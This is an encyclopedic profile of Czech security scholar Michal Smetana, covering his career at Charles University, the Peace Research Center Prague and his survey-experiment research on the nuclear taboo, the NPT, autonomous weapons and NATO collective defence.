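# Michal Smetana, director of the Peace Research Center Prague: career and research

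## Who is Michal Smetana, and what has the academic career been?

Michal Smetana is a Czech scholar of international security and an associate professor at Charles University in Prague. He directs the university's interdisciplinary Peace Research Center Prague (PRCP) and heads the Experimental Lab for International Security Studies (ELISS). Most of his work examines why states hold back from using nuclear weapons, how the rules about these weapons change, and what citizens and politicians would be willing to see done with them. His faculty profile page, Charles University's *doc. PhDr. Michal Smetana, Ph.D*, places this work at the intersection of security studies, international relations and political psychology.

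Since 2022 Smetana, a specialist on nuclear weapons, has also published on autonomous weapons, mainly with Ondřej Rosendorf and Marek Vranka. He and his co-authors test claims about public opinion in the debate on military AI, such as that the public will never accept machines that choose whom to kill, or that objections will fade once the machines work well.

### The basic terms

In international relations, a norm is a shared standard of what states may and may not do. Some norms are written into treaties, such as the ban on chemical weapons, and others rest on habit and expectation. A norm can survive a breach, depending largely on whether other governments treat the act as a breach and whether the government responsible denies it or makes excuses.

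The nuclear taboo is the idea that a strong norm, and not only fear of retaliation, holds states back from using nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, but either moral revulsion or fear could explain that. If only fear of nuclear retaliation mattered, states should be less restrained against enemies without nuclear weapons. Smetana described a test of this kind on Forum Radio, the podcast of the Charles University magazine. He and Michal Onderco had asked Russians about nuclear strikes in specific scenarios, and found them as averse to a strike on Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, as to one on NATO. That fits a taboo better than fear, though respondents may still have worried about how NATO would respond, and they are not the people who would order a strike.

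A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a text, so that researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the wording. In an invented example, 2,000 people read a short account of an air strike. Half read that a human pilot chose the target and half read that a computer did, but the accounts are otherwise identical. All 2,000 then say whether they approve of the strike. If 55 percent of the first group approve and 40 percent of the second, the estimated effect of having a computer choose the target is a fall in approval of 15 percentage points. An ordinary poll cannot isolate this effect, because people who like computers may differ from people who don't in age, politics and much else. Random assignment means the groups should be alike on average in all those respects, and with groups this large, a 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

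The weak point is that someone reading a paragraph at home may answer differently from how they would react in a war. Smetana told Forum Radio that his current project on NATO would therefore add video and sound, such as a mock news report about an invasion of Latvia, to bring out a stronger emotional response.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. It is also called a "lethal autonomous weapon system" or a "killer robot", a phrase that Smetana and his co-authors put in quotation marks in the titles of two articles. A drone does not meet this definition if a person chooses its targets, whether a pilot operates it by remote control or it flies and navigates by itself.

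### Degrees and habilitation

Smetana's 2024 *Academic CV* lists three degrees from the Faculty of Social Sciences at Charles University: a B.A. in International Area Studies (2008), an M.A. in Security Studies (2011) and a Ph.D. in International Relations (2017). He earned the master's degree summa cum laude, and the dean gave him an award for an excellent thesis the same year.

In 2022, Smetana completed a habilitation in political science at Masaryk University in Brno. This is a qualification above the doctorate, also used in Germany and Austria. The candidate submits a substantial body of research for review, gives a public lecture and answers questions, and the faculty's scientific board then votes. Successful candidates become a "docent", equivalent to an associate professor, and put "doc." before their name. The rank belongs to the person rather than to a particular job, which is why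 Smetana could become a docent in 2022 but take up a post as associate professor only in 2024.

Smetana's own procedure began on 17 September 2021 and ended on 1 June 2022, according to Masaryk University's official record, *doc. PhDr. Michal Smetana, Ph.D*. His thesis was titled *The Foundations of Nuclear Order: Norms, Attitudes, and International Institutions*. Of its three reviewers, one came from Smetana's own faculty, one from the Anglo-American University in Prague and one from the University of Innsbruck. The five members of the assessment board all came from outside Charles University, two from Masaryk and one each from Plzeň, Prešov in Slovakia and Heidelberg. Smetana chose to lecture on the legacy of Hiroshima and the nuclear "taboo" in world politics.

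On 9 May 2022, the scientific board of Masaryk University's Faculty of Social Studies voted on making Smetana a docent. Thirty of its 35 members were present and all thirty voted in favour, according to the minutes (*80. zápis z jednání Vědecké rady Fakulty sociálních studií Masarykovy univerzity*, 2022). Unanimous votes were common at that meeting, but mostly on routine business such as accreditations and examination panels, and the ballot on Smetana was secret. After a vote in favour, the dean sends the proposal to the rector, whose consent makes the candidate a docent, according to a Masaryk University manual.

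### Posts at Charles University

Smetana has spent his whole career in the faculty where he studied. He was teaching there by 2012. In 2013 and 2014, some years before he finished his doctorate, he was deputy head of the Centre for Doctoral Studies at the Institute of Political Studies and executive secretary of the Czech Political Science Association. He was a researcher and lecturer at the Institute from 2015 to 2023, and became director of the PRCP in 2020.

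In 2023 he moved to the faculty's Institute of International Studies as a senior researcher and head of a research centre. He became an associate professor in the institute's Department of North American Studies in 2024. The department fits his early work, since his first journal articles, in 2013 and 2014, dealt with American nuclear policy.

Smetana has done some of his work for governments. He lists research for the Czech Ministry of the Interior on how to spot early signs that a frozen conflict (one in which the fighting has stopped without a settlement) is about to escalate, and later on lessons from the COVID-19 pandemic for strategic communication. For the Czech cyber security agency, he worked on a project about volunteers in cyber defence. According to a biography from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, he has also written policy analyses for NATO and the Czech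 Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and he frequently appears in the media. In 2024 he was an external evaluator for a project on arms control and emerging technologies at the University of Hamburg's institute for peace research.

### Visiting positions

Before receiving his doctorate, Smetana held two visiting positions abroad. In 2015 he was a visiting research fellow at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies armaments and arms control, and in 2016 he was a visiting researcher at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF). The Frankfurt visit came through the EU Nonproliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a European network of research institutes. He names no project for either stay, but at the time he was leading a study, with a grant from Charles University, of nuclear weapons and tacit threats in international crises, a natural subject to pursue at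 both institutes.

Smetana's third stay, in 2019 and 2020, was a Fulbright-Masaryk post-doctoral fellowship at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). His project was "Moral Foundations of International Security: An Experimental Approach". In psychology, moral foundations are the basic concerns behind people's moral judgments, such as care for the vulnerable, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and purity. People weigh them differently, which may help explain why one person can approve of a military strike that appals another. In a 2021 article, Smetana and Vranka applied the idea to nuclear, chemical and conventional strikes.

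Smetana's most recent position was a visiting fellowship at All Souls College, Oxford, for Trinity Term 2026, the last of the academic year's three terms. The college's *Visiting Fellows 2025-2026*, published on 4 December 2024, lists him among the scholars who had accepted fellowships, and its list of fellows confirms the term. The college listed him under politics and international relations and named no project. According to its *Visiting Fellowships*, fellows come for one to three terms to study, do research and join in the academic life of the college and the university.

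### Teaching

Smetana has taught bachelor's, master's and doctoral students, on subjects ranging from strategic studies and arms control to research methods. He has also taught courses specifically on nuclear weapons. The EU Nonproliferation and Disarmament Consortium's notice for his winter 2021/2022 postgraduate course, *Politics of Nuclear (Non-)Proliferation*, recommends it to active students who like interactive teaching and challenging debates.

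Of Smetana's courses, "Crisis Games" has won the most prizes. He lists this bargaining exercise for master's students for every year from 2015 to 2023. According to Charles University's official description, *Crisis Games*, the teachers choose a military, economic or environmental crisis from the actual policy situation before the course begins. Students form groups, prepare their positions and take a session on bargaining theory. Everyone then travels to a remote place to play out the crisis for two and a half days, followed by a debriefing. The course aims to let students experience how hard it is to negotiate under pressure and to give them a reason to learn the background, since a delegation that doesn't know it will struggle to negotiate.

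In the 2026 edition, 38 students went to the Krkonoše mountains in nine teams, according to Charles University's *Crisis Games course* (2026). Seven teams played states, one played the European Union and one played the media in a fictional escalation between China and Taiwan.

The faculty gives "Golden Course" awards based on student evaluations. Smetana lists four from 2015, 2021 and 2022, three for Crisis Games and one for "Political Psychology in International Relations". Charles University's *Golden Courses for Summer semester 2020/21* (2021) lists both courses as winners for that semester. Five people taught Crisis Games that term, and Smetana taught the political psychology course with Rosendorf, his co-author on autonomous weapons.

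### Awards

In 2022 Smetana received the education minister's award for outstanding university teaching. Rectors, deans and student members of academic senates may nominate candidates, and under the current rules the ministry gives at most five awards a year, each worth up to 100,000 Czech crowns. The awards recognize specific teaching work from the previous three years. The Czech Ministry of Education (2025) says it chose Smetana for his use of simulations, games, student projects and student podcasts. It calls this approach unique in its field at Czech universities and worth copying, and also mentions his repeated Golden Course awards.

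The Neuron Foundation, which supports Czech science, gave Smetana its 2025 award for promising scientists in the social sciences. Each of that year's seven winners received 500,000 crowns, or about 20,000 euros according to *EU-funded researcher recognised for social science achievements* (2025), an article on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site. The foundation describes the prize as a reward for results so far and an encouragement to continue. A scientific council covering seven fields chooses the winners. Charles University's *Assoc. Prof. Michal Smetana from FSV UK received the Neuron Award* (2025) names only two earlier winners from his faculty, the economist Julie Chytilová in 2011 and Anežka Kuzmičová, from the institute of communication studies and journalism, in 2022.

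According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Our Director Michal Smetana won the Neuron Award for Promising Scientists 2025!* (2025), the jury praised Smetana for combining international relations, security studies and political psychology, and for bringing experimental methods from the natural sciences into that mixture. Both reasons concern how he works more than any single finding. The second presumably refers to random assignment, which is used in both survey experiments and drug trials.

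## How did the Peace Research Center Prague begin, and who works with Smetana?

The Peace Research Center Prague (PRCP) began in 2018 with a grant from UNCE, Charles University's programme for centres of excellence. The funding round ran for six years. Charles University's *UNCE 2018-2023 projects* (2021) lists 27 centres, three of them, including the PRCP, at Smetana's Faculty of Social Sciences. Nik Hynek, who had edited a book on nuclear disarmament with Smetana in 2015, led another of the three, which studied humans and machines in the international order.

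The PRCP's purpose was to study how to prevent, manage and transform conflicts. It chose three research areas for its first five years, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Peace Research Center Prague*:

- arms control and disarmament, which was already Smetana's main field;
- frozen conflicts, on which he had worked for the Czech Ministry of the Interior since 2015;
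- power shifts and world order, meaning what happens to international rules as some states gain power and others lose it.

The work on frozen conflicts produced a dataset, which Smetana published in 2021 with Kamil Klosek, Vojtěch Bahenský and Jan Ludvík, a security scholar at the same faculty. The centre still lists the dataset on its website, next to a database on the nuclear taboo.

The centre received a second UNCE grant in 2024 for a programme on the "Sources of International Disorder", which runs until 2029. Peace Research Center Prague's *Priority Research Areas* lists four such sources: competition between great powers, disruptive new technologies, the decline of democracy, and violence within states. Lawyers have taken part from the start, and the university's Faculty of Arts has now joined. Autonomous weapons fitted only under arms control in the first programme but now also come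 under new technologies, so they are more central to the centre's work than they were in 2018.

### Who founded the centre, and who leads it?

Charles University listed the Peace Research Center Prague among its funded centres under Harald Müller, a professor emeritus at Goethe University Frankfurt and former executive director of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), where Smetana had been a visiting researcher in 2016. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists Müller as principal investigator, the person responsible for the research under a grant, and Smetana as coordinator. The university names no founder in its grant records, and Smetana does not call himself one in his CVs.

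Smetana's 2023 CV, *Michal Smetana*, lists him as director from 2018, but his CV from a year later gives 2020. Possibly he ran the centre as coordinator from the beginning and became director in 2020, and the earlier CV counts both roles as director. Peace Research Center Prague's profile, *Michal Smetana*, still uses both titles, with "Director" at the top and "Head Researcher and Coordinator" in the first line of the biography. The later date seems safer, since it comes from the newer CV and fits the consortium's early description.

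Charles University's *Peace Research Center Prague II* lists Tomáš Weiss, a professor at the faculty who was also on the first team, as principal investigator of the second grant and Smetana as a team member. Smetana describes himself as project coordinator of both grants. A full professor has therefore been responsible for each grant while Smetana coordinated the project, and directing the centre is a separate job from holding its main grant.

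### From PEL to ELISS

The centre had an experimental group before it had ELISS, and that group was already interested in autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". Peace Research Center Prague's *PRCP Experimental Lab (PEL)* describes a team that used survey experiments and ideas from cognitive psychology, the study of how people perceive, remember and reason. When the centre wrote that description, apparently in 2021, the team had just published its article on moral foundations and had papers on autonomous weapons and nuclear disarmament on the way.

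In 2022 the group became the Experimental Lab for International Security Studies (ELISS), with money from PRIMUS, a Charles University programme that helps early-career researchers start their own teams. The university's magazine credits Smetana with founding the lab, and he is the grant's principal investigator. However, Peace Research Center Prague's *Our researchers are launching ELISS* presents the lab as the work of PEL, one of the centre's existing working groups. ELISS has had its own funding, but the centre still lists it as a working group.

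The lab's experiments are surveys, so it needs no special equipment. Its members study attitudes to military force, to nuclear, chemical, biological and autonomous weapons, to cyber strikes and to "hybrid threats", which mix pressure such as sabotage or disinformation with the threat of force. According to Charles University's *ELISS (PRIMUS)*, the lab runs experiments in Europe, the United States and some countries in Asia and the Middle East. It also surveys politicians where it can, which is much harder because there are few of them and they have little time.

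For one report, the ELISS lab surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland about nuclear arms control with Russia and China, according to *Ondřej Rosendorf*, a Peace Research Center Prague page of news about his and his colleagues' work. The same questionnaire included an experiment on the use of nuclear and chemical weapons. Combining the two saves money, because recruiting respondents in five countries is expensive and a single sample can both measure opinion and test what changes it.

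### MICROCODE

Smetana's largest project is "Microfoundations of Collective Defence" (MICROCODE). In September 2024 the European Research Council (ERC) awarded him a Starting Grant for it, worth 1.5 million euros over five years. These grants go to individual early-career researchers. Smetana told Charles University's magazine that he had rewritten the proposal perhaps fifty times and had three minutes to present it at the interview, without any aids.

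"Microfoundations" means explaining what states do by starting from what individuals think. Here the question is whether NATO members would defend each other, and how far that depends on their citizens. NATO's founding treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but it lets each member take the action it "deems necessary". A government could send an army or only equipment, such as helmets. Because governments have that much discretion, voters who do not want to fight may greatly affect what they do.

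Peace Research Center Prague's *MICROCODE* divides the research into three stages:

1. How do individuals in allied countries form a view on defending an ally?
2. How do these views add up to public opinion, given what people hear from friends, experts, the media and politicians?
3. When and how does public opinion change what decision-makers think?

Smetana's main hypothesis, set out in his project summary on CORDIS, is that the role of public opinion depends on the type of attack. He expects opinion to have a limited role if one state openly invades another. In the "grey zone", where it is unclear what has happened or who is responsible, he expects opinion to be more polarized, easier to change and more important to politicians. If tanks with Russian markings crossed into Latvia, for example, most people in other NATO countries would probably see an attack on an ally. If armed men without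 insignia took over a Latvian border town instead, some would see an invasion and others a local uprising, and a minister's speech or a news report could change many of their minds. Evidence that opinion is just as easy to change after an open invasion would count against the hypothesis.

Smetana plans to test this with videos. Researchers used to ask people about past events, and later showed them texts or pictures. Smetana told Charles University's magazine that AI now makes it easy to produce versions of a video that differ only in details such as which state attacked whom, or how. Video also ensures that all respondents have the same situation in mind. When a text mentions "an attack", one reader may imagine a missile and another a riot.

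A video contains much more detail than a paragraph, so changing the attacker may also change the uniforms, flags and voices. Viewers may react to any of these. The researchers will have to check that the detail they meant to change caused the difference in responses.

The third stage looks like the hardest. An experiment on citizens can show that an argument changes their minds, but not that a defence minister would then act differently. The team therefore also plans interviews with decision-makers, as well as focus groups. It has some experience to draw on, since Smetana, Lauren Sukin, Stephen Herzog and Marek Vranka published an article in 2025 on how public opinion affects elite views on using nuclear weapons. Sukin, a specialist in international relations at the London School of Economics, is also on the MICROCODE team, with Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf. The first results have appeared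 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to Charles University's *Are Europe and the US still allies?*

Smetana hopes the findings will help governments explain collective defence to the public. The same knowledge could also help someone weaken support for an ally, which is a problem with most research on persuasion.

### The collaborators

Smetana now rarely publishes alone. His CV from early 2024 lists 17 journal articles dated 2021 to 2024, and only one has no co-author. He wrote seven with Michal Onderčo and six with Vranka, and Rosendorf co-wrote five of those six. Onderčo and Vranka both belong to ELISS, but none of the 17 articles has both as authors.

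Onderčo is a professor of international relations at Erasmus University Rotterdam. He is the first of the three collaborators to appear on Smetana's publication list, with a 2018 article they wrote together on states that break international norms. Their later work is mostly about what Europeans and Russians think of nuclear weapons. It includes surveys in Germany and the Netherlands, often with Tom Etienne as a third author, and a comparison of German citizens' views with those of members of parliament. Onderčo is also on the team for the centre's second grant.

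Marek Vranka teaches at the faculty's Institute of Communication Studies and Journalism and leads the Prague Experimental Laboratory for Social Sciences. His Peace Research Center Prague profile, *Marek Vranka*, lists his subjects as social psychology and decision making, especially morality and dishonesty. In 2021 he published a study of selection effects on dishonest behaviour with three colleagues, including Petr Houdek, who is also a member of ELISS. Vranka's background is useful because questions about bombing a city are partly about moral judgment, which psychologists have long experience of measuring.

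Rosendorf contributes expertise on autonomous weapons. He received his doctorate from Charles University in March 2024, after stays at the University of Copenhagen and the Australian National University and internships at the Czech foreign ministry and NATO. From 2018 to 2022, Smetana supervised a university grant, "Mapping the Debate on Autonomous Weapon Systems". Smetana's CV does not list the student who held it, but the subject and dates fit Rosendorf.

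Rosendorf now works on a project on arms control and emerging technologies at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute (IFSH), while keeping his research posts at the PRCP and ELISS. Smetana was an external evaluator for the same project in 2024. IFSH's *Dr. Ondřej Rosendorf* lists lethal autonomous weapons as a particular focus of his work. IFSH's *The Unintended Consequences of German Deterrence*, published in February 2026, still listed him in this role at the institute.

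Rosendorf published "Predictors of Support for a Ban on Killer Robots" in *Contemporary Security Policy* in 2021, before the joint experiments on autonomous weapons appeared. The article examines which characteristics of states go with support for a ban. It treats a ban as preventive arms control, which means restricting a weapon before armies come to depend on it. One precedent is the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which states agreed to before anyone had used such lasers widely in war. The study covers the positions of governments, which negotiate treaties and which surveys of citizens cannot capture.

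Müller brought the new centre long experience in arms control and nonproliferation, and a connection to one of Germany's main peace research institutes. He is not a co-author on any of the articles in Smetana's CV. Another early member from Germany, Carmen Wunderlich of the University of Duisburg-Essen, co-edited a 2021 forum with Smetana on research into the nuclear taboo.

### Replication and open science

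Smetana has also spoken publicly in favour of replication, or repeating a study to see whether the result holds. Charles University reported that he said in an interview for EOSC CZ, a Czech open science initiative, that even a prestigious journal may not guarantee flawless research. In its summary, the university describes replication as one of the tools for finding weak points in scientific knowledge.

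The argument applies strongly to survey experiments. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Someone who makes twenty independent comparisons where no real differences exist still has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" result. If only that result is published, readers will mistake it for a real difference.

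In a January 2023 Charles University interview, *Ing. Mgr. Marek Vranka*, Vranka recalls joining some of the first large international replication projects in psychology in 2013, including Many Labs, in which dozens of teams repeated the same published experiments. He tries to preregister his own studies, which means recording what he will measure and how he will analyse it before he collects the data. This prevents a researcher from quietly picking the best of twenty comparisons afterwards. Vranka adds that writing the plan can also expose mistakes while there is still time to correct them.

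He also shares his materials, data and analysis scripts. He argues that people prepare their work more carefully when someone else might check it. He thinks the main obstacle is that universities and funders judge researchers more by their results than by how they got them. Open science can mean fewer publications, because it makes it harder to rework the data until a result is significant.

The group has also preregistered research on AI. In February 2026, Rosendorf and his colleagues published a preregistered experiment on autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China.

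## How did the research go from nuclear norms to survey experiments?

Smetana first studied treaties and diplomacy, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five nuclear-weapon states have committed to negotiating on disarmament.

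Smetana's early work often dealt with the slow progress on disarmament. Charles University's publication list includes a 2015 article on "virtual arsenals", the idea that states could dismantle their weapons but keep the means to rebuild them. "Stuck on disarmament", from 2016, is about the European Union at the treaty's 2015 review conference. In 2018 he published "The Prague Agenda: An Obituary?", about the programme Barack Obama announced in Prague in 2009 for moving towards a world without nuclear weapons.

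### Nuclear Deviance

In his book *Nuclear Deviance* (2020), Smetana examines how a state comes to be seen as a nuclear rule-breaker. He draws on a school of sociology that holds that an act is deviant only when others succeed in treating it that way. Nuclear norms are vague enough to allow this in many cases. Above-ground tests, for example, were once normal for a nuclear power but later became unacceptable.

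*Review Essay 290* (Rabinowitz, 2020), a review of the book, describes how the process works. Powerful states try to attach the label to a country. If they succeed, the country has to manage the stigma, for instance by denying the act or turning the accusation against its accusers. When governments argue about the label, they also argue about where acceptable behaviour ends, so the rules can change along with the country's reputation.

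Iran shows both effects. It denied wanting nuclear weapons and attacked its accusers, but failed to win over the non-aligned states. The 2015 nuclear deal then removed part of the stigma by implicitly recognizing Iran's right to enrich uranium, which the United States and some allies had tried to restrict. Meanwhile, Washington and its allies used the crisis to promote a stricter "gold standard" for other countries, under which those starting a civilian nuclear programme give up uranium enrichment and plutonium production. The United Arab Emirates accepted this, but Saudi Arabia refused.

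India shed almost all of its stigma. It had never joined the NPT, and its nuclear tests in 1998 brought worldwide condemnation. But its global standing was rising, and the United States worked to change the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that export nuclear technology, in India's favour. North Korea had no such sponsor and largely failed to shed its stigma. South Korea and Egypt had also violated their commitments under the treaty, yet other governments never treated them as "rogue" states.

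Rabinowitz's main criticism is that the theory understates the role of the United States, which used its influence for or against the country in all three cases. This leaves open whether other states could impose or remove a stigma without it. The problem is serious for the book, because if the outcome always follows American policy, power alone may explain it. A case in which other states removed a country's stigma against American wishes would help to distinguish the effect of stigma from that of power.

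### Can breaking the rules strengthen a treaty?

If a dispute over a violation can change the rules, it may also improve them. Smetana and O'Mahoney (2021) argue in *NPT as an antifragile system* that such disputes have improved the NPT. "Antifragile" is the writer Nassim Taleb's word for things that get better under stress, as muscles do.

Joseph O'Mahoney, a specialist in international relations at the University of Reading, and Smetana look for four reactions to a violation: members condemn it together, clarify what the rule means, draw a sharper line between themselves and outsiders, and create new rules or institutions. They would count a loss of members or less ambitious goals as damage to the treaty and evidence against their argument.

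Their first case is India's underground nuclear explosion of 1974, which the Indian government called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had agreed to build. Canada cut off nuclear assistance at once and did not resume cooperation until 2010. Exporting states set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States and Canada also pressed several countries to ratify the treaty by linking nuclear supplies to ratification. Italy and South Korea ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

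Iraq, by contrast, was a member that cheated. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a secret weapons programme that normal inspections had missed because they covered only the nuclear material a state had declared. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a model "Additional Protocol" that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places at short notice. By the end of 2020, such protocols were in force with 136 states.

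Reform followed both violations, but two cases cannot show how often this happens. Smetana and O'Mahoney accept that a violation by one of the five nuclear-weapon states might be much more damaging. They also say that violations must stay rare and that members must be willing to punish them. Uppsala University (2026) cites research with a similar condition, that norms degenerate when states challenge them and nobody enforces them.

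It is less clear whether members are still willing and able to do so. In 2021 Smetana and O'Mahoney saw little evidence that recent violations threatened the treaty's future. The Uppsala text raises the question of whether cohesion around the norm is weakening. After the treaty's 2026 review conference, NTI, an American nuclear-risk organization, called the treaty largely successful but wrote that the political conditions that made it possible no longer exist.

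### Why experiments?

All this work relies on what governments say and do. A diplomat may condemn a nuclear test out of conviction, to please an ally or because everyone else is condemning it, and the official statement would read the same. Such statements also reveal little about what citizens think. A survey experiment can test people's attitudes more directly.

Smetana and Onderčo (2023) recall in *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* that a 2013 survey experiment by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found Americans much less averse to nuclear strikes than scholars had thought. Many similar studies followed. Smetana began moving towards the method around 2018, when he won a grant from the International Studies Association to extend research on the nuclear taboo to more countries. He then spent a Fulbright year at Stanford working on an experimental approach to morality and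 security.

The grant supported *Forum* (Smetana and Wunderlich 2021), a collection of short journal contributions by pioneers of the taboo debate and newer researchers. The first generation of researchers had used archives and interviews to study decision-makers, and the second had used large survey experiments to study the public. The forum was meant to open the way to a third. It raised two questions about the surveys: whether the views of ordinary people are good evidence about a norm that leaders have to keep, and whether high approval of nuclear strikes means that the norm is weakening. Smetana has since surveyed politicians and officials, and has repeated a survey after three years to see whether attitudes had changed.

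His first published experiments, two surveys with the psychologist Marek Vranka, also appeared in 2021. *How moral foundations shape public approval of nuclear, chemical, and conventional strikes* (Smetana and Vranka, 2021) examined how approval of a strike varies with people's moral values and with information about deaths on each side. Respondents were more averse to chemical strikes than to nuclear or conventional ones, which is surprising if people judge weapons by their destructive power. One possible reason is that almost every state has accepted a complete ban on chemical weapons, while nuclear-armed states still describe their own arsenals as essential.

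A later American experiment by Lauren Sukin, Stephen Herzog and colleagues produced a different ranking of weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes how they randomly varied the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the effectiveness of a strike. Respondents liked nuclear weapons least, below biological and chemical ones. The different design may explain this, or the war in Ukraine may have made nuclear weapons seem more frightening. In both studies, however, people cared about the kind of weapon as well as the number of deaths.

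### The commitment trap

American presidents have long hinted that they might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. In 2000 Sagan warned that such hints could become a "commitment trap". If the attack came anyway, a president might feel forced to use nuclear weapons to avoid looking weak.

Smetana, Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf tested whether American voters would punish a president for not using nuclear weapons. In an experiment published in 2024, 1,001 adults read social media posts by a fictional President Smith about an expected North Korean chemical attack. One group read only that the attack was coming. Another read a vague threat that put "all military options" on the table, and a third read an explicit nuclear threat. In every version, North Korea then attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa and killed 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Smith responded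 with nuclear weapons in half of the endings and without them in the other half. Respondents rated the president's handling of the crisis on a seven-point scale.

When Smith responded without nuclear weapons after a vague threat, respondents' approval was about the same as if there had been no threat (p = 0.627, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 63 percent of the time). After a vague threat, they disapproved more of a nuclear response than of a non-nuclear one. Holding back after an explicit threat did lower the president's approval. Neither threat made respondents more likely to prefer nuclear use themselves.

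The researchers used another 151 respondents to check whether people had missed the hint in the vague threat. These respondents thought a nuclear response only slightly less likely after the vague threat than after the explicit one. The difference was not significant, although such a small sample could easily miss a moderate difference.

The three authors point out that voters are only part of the trap. A president might still fear for the country's reputation among allies and enemies, or might wrongly expect voters to punish restraint. The findings also suggest that vague threats are less useful than they look, since an enemy has less reason to believe a threat that a president can drop without consequences.

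### Russians before and after the invasion

In 2021, Smetana and Michal Onderčo surveyed a representative sample of 1,507 Russians. Respondents read about a war with NATO in the Baltics in which Moscow considered a limited strike to avert defeat. They were significantly more averse to nuclear strikes than to equivalent conventional missile strikes. They objected to a demonstration nuclear explosion in an unpopulated area about as much as to a nuclear strike later in the war.

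After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, open talk of nuclear strikes became common on Russian television. Smetana told the Charles University Forum that he and Onderčo had expected this to make nuclear use seem more normal to the public. In June 2024 they tested the idea with the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, on a representative sample of 1,600 people in 50 regions.

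In *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Smetana and Onderčo (2024) found that Russian support for a nuclear strike on NATO had barely changed, from 28 percent in 2021 to 29 percent in 2024. In the 2024 scenario, the target was a NATO base in Poland, and Russia would be defeated in the Baltics if it did not strike. In another scenario, Russia would lose Crimea unless it struck a military target in Ukraine, and 72 percent still opposed the strike. A demonstration explosion over the Black Sea was somewhat more popular, with 36 percent support.

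The two authors first took these results as a sign that Russians' belief in the nuclear taboo was "rather firm". The 2025 journal version has a more complicated explanation. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*, nuclear talk may have made the idea of using nuclear weapons more normal while the war made people more afraid of NATO's retaliation, and the two effects cancelled out. If so, the aversion to nuclear use is partly fear, and support could rise if that fear faded.

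A more general Levada question produced a less reassuring result. Russia Matters' *Majority of Russians Favor Talks to End Ukraine War* reports that about a third of Russians, a growing share, thought nuclear use in the current conflict would be justified. That is close to the 28 to 36 percent in the experiment, so the two polls differ more in trend than in level. Smetana prefers precise scenarios because respondents then know what they are approving. But calling a strike "justified" is a different judgment from agreeing to one in a described war, and opinions about justification could shift first.

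Smetana argues that the Kremlin pays attention to public opinion, so a firm majority against nuclear strikes could matter. He thinks public opinion matters much more in authoritarian states than scholars used to believe, and in some ways even more than in democracies, because dictators depend on certain parts of society and fear losing their support. He calls the Kremlin almost "obsessed" with polling. His main example is that the government waited until September 2022 to call up reservists, although doing so soon after the first Russian attack faltered would have made military sense. He thinks it waited because it feared the public's reaction.

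The example supports a limited version of the claim, because public opinion may have delayed mobilization but did not prevent it. The public also has months to object to a call-up, whereas a nuclear strike would be over before anyone could protest. Smetana continued this work in a 2025 article on whether Russian leaders, too, face a backlash at home when they fail to carry out threats.

### Do politicians follow the public?

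Democratic leaders have more reason to listen to voters but may not share their views. In *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) found American national security elites significantly more reluctant than the public to support nuclear use. Citizens who knew or cared more about nuclear weapons answered more like the elites. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf also found substantial gaps between British parliamentarians and citizens in support for nuclear and chemical strikes. But Onderčo and Smetana found that German elites and the German public both strongly opposed any military use of the American nuclear weapons based in Germany, even in response to a Russian nuclear strike.

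Smetana has also studied such gaps on other subjects. He and Czech colleagues found in a survey that members of parliament supported pro-Israel policies more than citizens did and blamed Palestinians more for the conflict. In a Peace Research Center Prague policy brief with Daniel Prokop, he argued that the Czech Republic's uncritical support for Israel during the war in Gaza undermined its credibility on human rights.

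A gap between leaders and citizens does not show whether leaders would change their minds if they knew what citizens wanted. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Responsiveness*, tested this on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees in policy roles. The researchers varied how much public support for a nuclear strike participants read about, in three scenarios. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarizes the results:

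| Scenario | Effect of high public support |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear first use after an Iranian chemical attack | Participants became more willing to endorse a strike and more likely to expect one from their own country |
| Retaliation for a North Korean nuclear strike | British officials responded to it; there was no significant effect on American officials or British parliamentarians |
| A nuclear conflict between India and Pakistan | All groups found India's nuclear threats more credible |

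Smetana and his co-authors suggest that other considerations matter more than public opinion once an enemy has broken the taboo. In the Iranian case nobody has yet used a nuclear weapon, so public opinion has more room to affect the decision. The experiment is better evidence about politicians than a survey of citizens would be, but most of its participants would have no direct say in ordering a strike. In a real crisis there might also be no time to conduct a poll.

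The article led to a dispute with Florian Eblenkamp, advocacy coordinator at the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). It began on social media, and the Prague centre then published a critique by Eblenkamp and a reply by Herzog, a professor at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Eblenkamp's objections concerned both the study's academic merits and its policy implications.

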